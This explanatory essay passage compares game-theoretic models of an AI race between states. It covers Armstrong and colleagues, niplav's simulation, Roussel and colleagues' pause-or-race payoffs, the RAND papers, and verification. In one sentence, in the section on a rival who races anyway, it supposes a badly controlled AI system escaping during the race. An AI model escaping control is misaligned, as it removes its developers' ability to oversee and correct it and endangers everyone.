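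Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, because "friendly teams make friendly AIs." An agreement to share the future's resources would work in the same way, since it would make losing the race less bad for each team. But no team in this model can choose to stop. One of them always builds the AI, and they decide only how much care to take.

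### A simulation of racing China

Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate the odds for any actual race. The online writer niplav (2024) tried to in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a dialogue between a supporter of pausing and a sceptic. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each uncertain input at random from a range the author finds plausible, repeats this many thousands of times, and averages the results.

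A value of 0 stands for extinction, and 1 stands for a future in which a joint international project builds the AI without time pressure and humanity survives. The table below lists the averages of the main inputs, with the expected value calculated by hand in the last column.

| What happens | Risk of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
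| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China builds the AI unopposed | 15% | 0.85 | about 0.72 |
| A joint project builds the AI | 2% | 1 | 0.98 |

On these figures, a Chinese-led future without a race is worth about 0.89 times as much as an American-led one, so r is about 0.89. Racing still came out ahead despite this mild view of the rival, averaging 0.754 against 0.722 for leaving China unopposed, although niplav had expected the opposite.

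The figure for not racing is 0.85 × 0.85. The figure for racing lies between 0.64 and 0.855, depending on how often the United States wins. A figure of 0.754 requires the United States to win about 53% of the time.

This is surprisingly low, given that niplav assumed the United States was a year ahead. The simulation draws the two countries' finishing dates separately from very wide ranges, so a one-year lead makes little difference. In one run the American date might be 2060 and the Chinese date 2036, as if the AI were hard to build in one country and easy in the other.

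A reader suggested setting China's date one year after the American one, give or take about a year. The United States would then win about 84% of the time, and racing would be worth about 0.82. niplav later linked the two dates and reported that the results hardly changed. They should have changed a good deal if the link was as close as the reader proposed.

The odds of winning are therefore a guess, though there is some reason to think the United States has a better than even chance. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, and estimates that this gives the United States a lead of one to two years. Anthropic's estimate of the lead in finished models was more cautious, at least several months.

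The result is just as sensitive to the risk from an unopposed Chinese project. If that risk were 11% instead of 15%, racing and not racing would be about equal. Another reader thought it should be below the 10% for an American victory in a race, because a country that is not racing has time to be careful. Nobody has evidence that could settle a difference of a few percentage points.

niplav had chosen these risks to suit a typical reader, and privately thought the danger was much greater. In a later discussion the author put the risk of extinction at about 60%, mostly from races, and at about 45% without a race. If the values of the surviving futures stay the same, racing is then worth about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47, so the result is reversed. Even a United States that was certain to win would get only 0.38 by racing.

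Someone who agreed with niplav about the dangers of AI could still favour racing, but only if they had a much lower opinion of Chinese rule. At these higher risks, racing with roughly even odds of winning is better only if r is below about 0.59, assuming that a Chinese future is worth the same with or without a race. If the United States is certain to win, the limit is about 0.73.

### The odds needed for a joint project

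The simulation also covers an attempt to persuade China to join an international project. Success is worth 0.98, and failure means that China builds the AI unopposed. niplav tried two probabilities of success. At 10% the attempt scored 0.748, slightly below racing, and at 20% it scored 0.774. niplav therefore concludes that a joint project is the better aim if its chance of success is at least 20%.

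But the two options become equal well before that. Leaving China unopposed is worth about 0.033 less than racing, and each percentage point of success closes the gap by about 0.0026, so a chance of about 13% is enough. This matters because 13% lies between the 10% that the sceptic in the dialogue finally calls believable and the 20% the sceptic calls too high.

The 13% depends on the other guesses too. If the United States had an 84% chance of winning a race, the joint project would need about a 38% chance. If the odds of winning a race stayed about even but the joint future were worth only 0.9, perhaps because of compromises with the Chinese government, the project would need about a 20% chance.

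On the other hand, the comparison assumes that the United States must give up racing to negotiate. A reader pointed out that the country could propose a joint project and race only if China refused. If talks had no downside, any chance of success would make them worth trying. But talks would take time and might use up some of the American lead. If failed talks lowered the American chance of winning a race from 53% to 43%, the talks would need about a 9% chance of success to be worthwhile.

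Some readers thought American willingness to race would also make China more likely to agree, because China could not expect to win by refusing. But American preparations to race might convince China that the offer was insincere. niplav did not know how to include such reactions and regretted leaving them out of the simulation, in which American restraint never makes China more likely to hold back.

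### When it makes sense to pause

Roussel and colleagues do include the rival's choice. In their model of two states, each decision to race or pause affects who wins and how dangerous the result is. Four quantities determine the best choice when the states are equally capable:

- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.
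- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of a catastrophe, C, uses the same units, so a catastrophe is worth −C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck there is in the race. When σ is close to 0, even a slightly faster state nearly always wins.

As in the 2013 model, safety slows development. When σ is 0.1 and two states are equally capable, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The state has to decide whether that increase is worth a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

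A "pause" here is closer to very careful development than to a permanent ban. If both states pause, each still has an even chance of ending up with superintelligence, and there is no risk at all, which no real programme could guarantee.

When W is 1, r is C/(1 + C), so we can put the payoffs on the usual scale. If the catastrophe is extinction, the payoffs are as follows.

| Relative value of the rival's future (r) | Both pause | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
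|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

At r = 0.5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. At r = 0.95, which they call Safe Harmony, pausing is better whatever the rival does. At r = 0.8, which they call Trust, each state does better by doing what its rival does, whether that is pausing or racing.

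Their equations give the values of C and r at which one world changes into another. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if C is at least 1.59 (r of about 0.61 or more). It is the best reply to a racing rival only if C is at least 8.86 (r of about 0.90 or more). Two governments that put r between these limits could each be willing to pause if the other did, and still race because each feared the other would.

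Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage (W) is smaller or the cost of catastrophe (C) is larger. These two quantities affect the equations only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which equals 1 − r and is the same as enmity in the 2013 model. Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival when enmity is below about 0.39, and to a racing rival when it is below about 0.10.

### What verification can do

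In the world of Trust, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. The threshold is about 31% at r = 0.8 and about 66% at r = 0.7. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma of this kind, not a prisoner's dilemma. Satellites and inspectors that caught most violations might well give each side enough confidence to pause.

Verification is much less useful outside this range. If r is below 0.61, a government that is certain its rival has paused has a better opportunity to win by racing. It would keep to an agreement only if breaking it led to a penalty, such as sanctions or the sabotage of its data centres. If r is above 0.90, the government would pause even without an agreement. So racing is a trust dilemma for governments with a moderately favourable view of their rival, but not for those that regard its victory as a disaster.

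Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which accepts more risk also moves faster. Under this assumption, doubling the risk of catastrophe from racing to 30% lowers the limit against a pausing rival to about 0.37 but raises the limit against a racing rival to about 0.96. More governments would then be willing to pause together, but fewer would be willing to pause alone. If the added risk brought no extra speed, the limits would fall to about 0.23 and 0.75 respectively, making pausing more attractive in both cases.

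Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limits fall to about 0.43 and 0.68, because racing gives a state less control over the outcome. A government that overestimates how much extra haste improves its chances of winning may therefore race when it should pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful. They cite a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a poll in which 64% of Americans took a similar view, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. Much of this evidence is about how likely people think a catastrophe is, whereas C measures how bad it would be. Most people already agree that extinction would be extremely bad. The poll also covered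 only Americans, and the model requires both governments to want a pause.

### The advantage of being ahead

When one state is clearly stronger, the equations sometimes give a fourth result, in which the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy. If the leader pauses and the weaker state races, the weaker state's chance of winning rises from 12% to about 38%. With the earlier values of s and σ, the states make these choices whenever r is between about 0.57 and 0.78. The leader is already likely to win, so racing would gain it little and make its victory more dangerous, while the weaker state has much more to gain from taking a risk.

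If the United States is well ahead, its strength would be the reason for restraint, even if China kept racing. The overall chance of catastrophe would then be about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. But Americans would have to accept a much larger chance of losing, and an election or a frightening intelligence report could make that very hard for a president to defend.

### A rival who races anyway

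Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a different conclusion about a rival who races anyway. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that finishes first gains more than the other, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to finish first. If either country accelerates, both suffer harm, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

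Abraham and colleagues compare this shared loss with what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If the gain is larger, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the loss is larger, both can hold back if each expects the other to. So far this agrees with Roussel and colleagues. But in the RAND model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, however large the loss, because it will bear that loss anyway and may as well try to finish first.

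The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whose precautions matter. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's do, so a careful country prevents the catastrophe by finishing first. Abraham and colleagues assume that the rival's haste endangers everyone even if the careful country wins. The first assumption makes sense if the winner's superintelligence could immediately stop all others. The second is more plausible if a badly controlled system could escape during the race, or if the losing country carried on and built its own superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues list this last possibility among the limitations of their model.

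A third set of assumptions comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026. If both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. A side that races alone is certain to finish first. The post assumes that winning would improve on the unchanged world by as much as losing would worsen it, so the value of the unchanged world lies halfway between the two. At r = 0.8 that world is worth 0.9, and racing while the rival holds back is worth 1 minus the risk of catastrophe, so racing is worse if the risk is above 10%. The threshold is 25% at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 0.

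The table compares the three sets of assumptions at a 15% risk. In the first two rows, a side that races alone also has an 82% chance of winning.

| Assumption | Holding back is better if the rival holds back and r is | Holding back is better if the rival races and r is |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's precautions matter | above about 0.61 | above about 0.90 |
| Haste by either side endangers everyone | above about 0.57 | never, for any r below 1 |
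| If both hold back, nobody builds superintelligence | above 0.70 | never, for any r below 1 |

The models give roughly similar results for when mutual restraint could last. A government that puts r at 0.8 should be willing to hold back if its rival does, and one that puts it at 0.5 should not. The models differ on whether holding back alone ever makes sense. It does only in the first row, and then only for a government that hardly minds losing.

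This makes the numerical case for an agreement much stronger than the case for stopping alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states that both pause do better than two that both race for any r of 0 or more, because they have the same chances of winning without the 15% risk. Even governments that think the worst of each other would therefore benefit from a treaty, as long as something stopped them from breaking it.

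A strong leader might still refuse an equal share of a safe future. If it would win 88% of the time and puts r at 0.5, a race in which both sides take the 15% risk is worth about 0.80 to it, while the equal share is worth only 0.75. At r = 0.8, the same leader would prefer the equal share, worth 0.90, to the race, worth about 0.83. A strong leader with a low opinion of its rival would therefore need an offer of more than half to agree.

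### A race that lasts for years

All of these calculations treat the race as a single decision, but governments can change their policies as they learn more. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that continues until AGI arrives. Each year before then still brings some economic return, and restraint can last if careful development brings a higher return in those years than hasty development.

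Suppose a country that accelerates alone would gain 10 units if AGI arrived that year, after allowing for the extra risk. If AGI did not arrive, the country would end the year 1 unit worse off than if it had developed carefully. If the chance of AGI is 5% a year, accelerating brings an average gain of 0.5 units a year and an average loss of 0.95, so the country should hold back. If the chance is 20%, the average gain is 2 and the average loss only 0.8, so it should accelerate. Agreements to hold back are therefore easier to keep when both sides think AGI is still far away, and governments that delay until it looks close may wait too long.

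Careful development may not earn more, since companies that release better products sooner usually attract more customers. Abraham and colleagues show that restraint can also survive if each country threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. This works only if mutual care still earns more than mutual haste and each country can detect when the other accelerates. The threat is also dangerous, because a single false alarm could set off the race it was meant to prevent.

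A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Risk accumulates in the same way over ten nuclear crises in a row. A country that expects the danger to keep growing has more reason to stop early than one that considers only a single year.

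### Assumptions that could change the answer

A reader of the August post objected to the assumption that winning is as much better than the present as losing is worse. A safe superintelligence might cure diseases, prevent ageing and let humanity use resources far beyond the Earth. If a world that never built it would be worth only half as much as a safe win, a side could justify a risk of up to 50% even if its rival had stopped. That would be a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but it is a weak reason to build it now, because a twenty-year delay would lose very little of a future that lasts a million years. The delay would matter far more to people who hope that AI will save their own lives, some of whom may be making the decision.

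Only Abraham and colleagues include war in their calculation, as part of the shared cost. An attempt to win the AI race could provoke a nuclear attack, which would make racing more dangerous than the risk of losing control of AI alone suggests. A moratorium that governments enforced with air strikes could also lead to war, so niplav's 2% risk for a joint project may be too low if the project has to stop everyone else from building AI.

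The models of mutual restraint also assume that both sides have the same opinion of each other and agree about the danger. Suppose that, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, one state puts r at 0.8 and its equally strong rival puts it at 0.5. The rival will race whatever the first state does. The first state then gets 0.77 by racing and 0.74 by pausing, so it races too, although it would have paused if its rival had shared its view. One government with a low enough opinion of the other can therefore cause both to race.

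Changing such an opinion may take decades, but governments can be more careful in the meantime about what they reveal. In the 2013 model, teams became more reckless when they knew each other's capabilities, whereas the later models depend on each side knowing whether the other has stopped. An inspector who visits a data centre may learn both how capable a team is and whether it has stopped. The safest arrangement would confirm that nobody was training a superintelligence, but would not reveal how quickly anyone could finish one.
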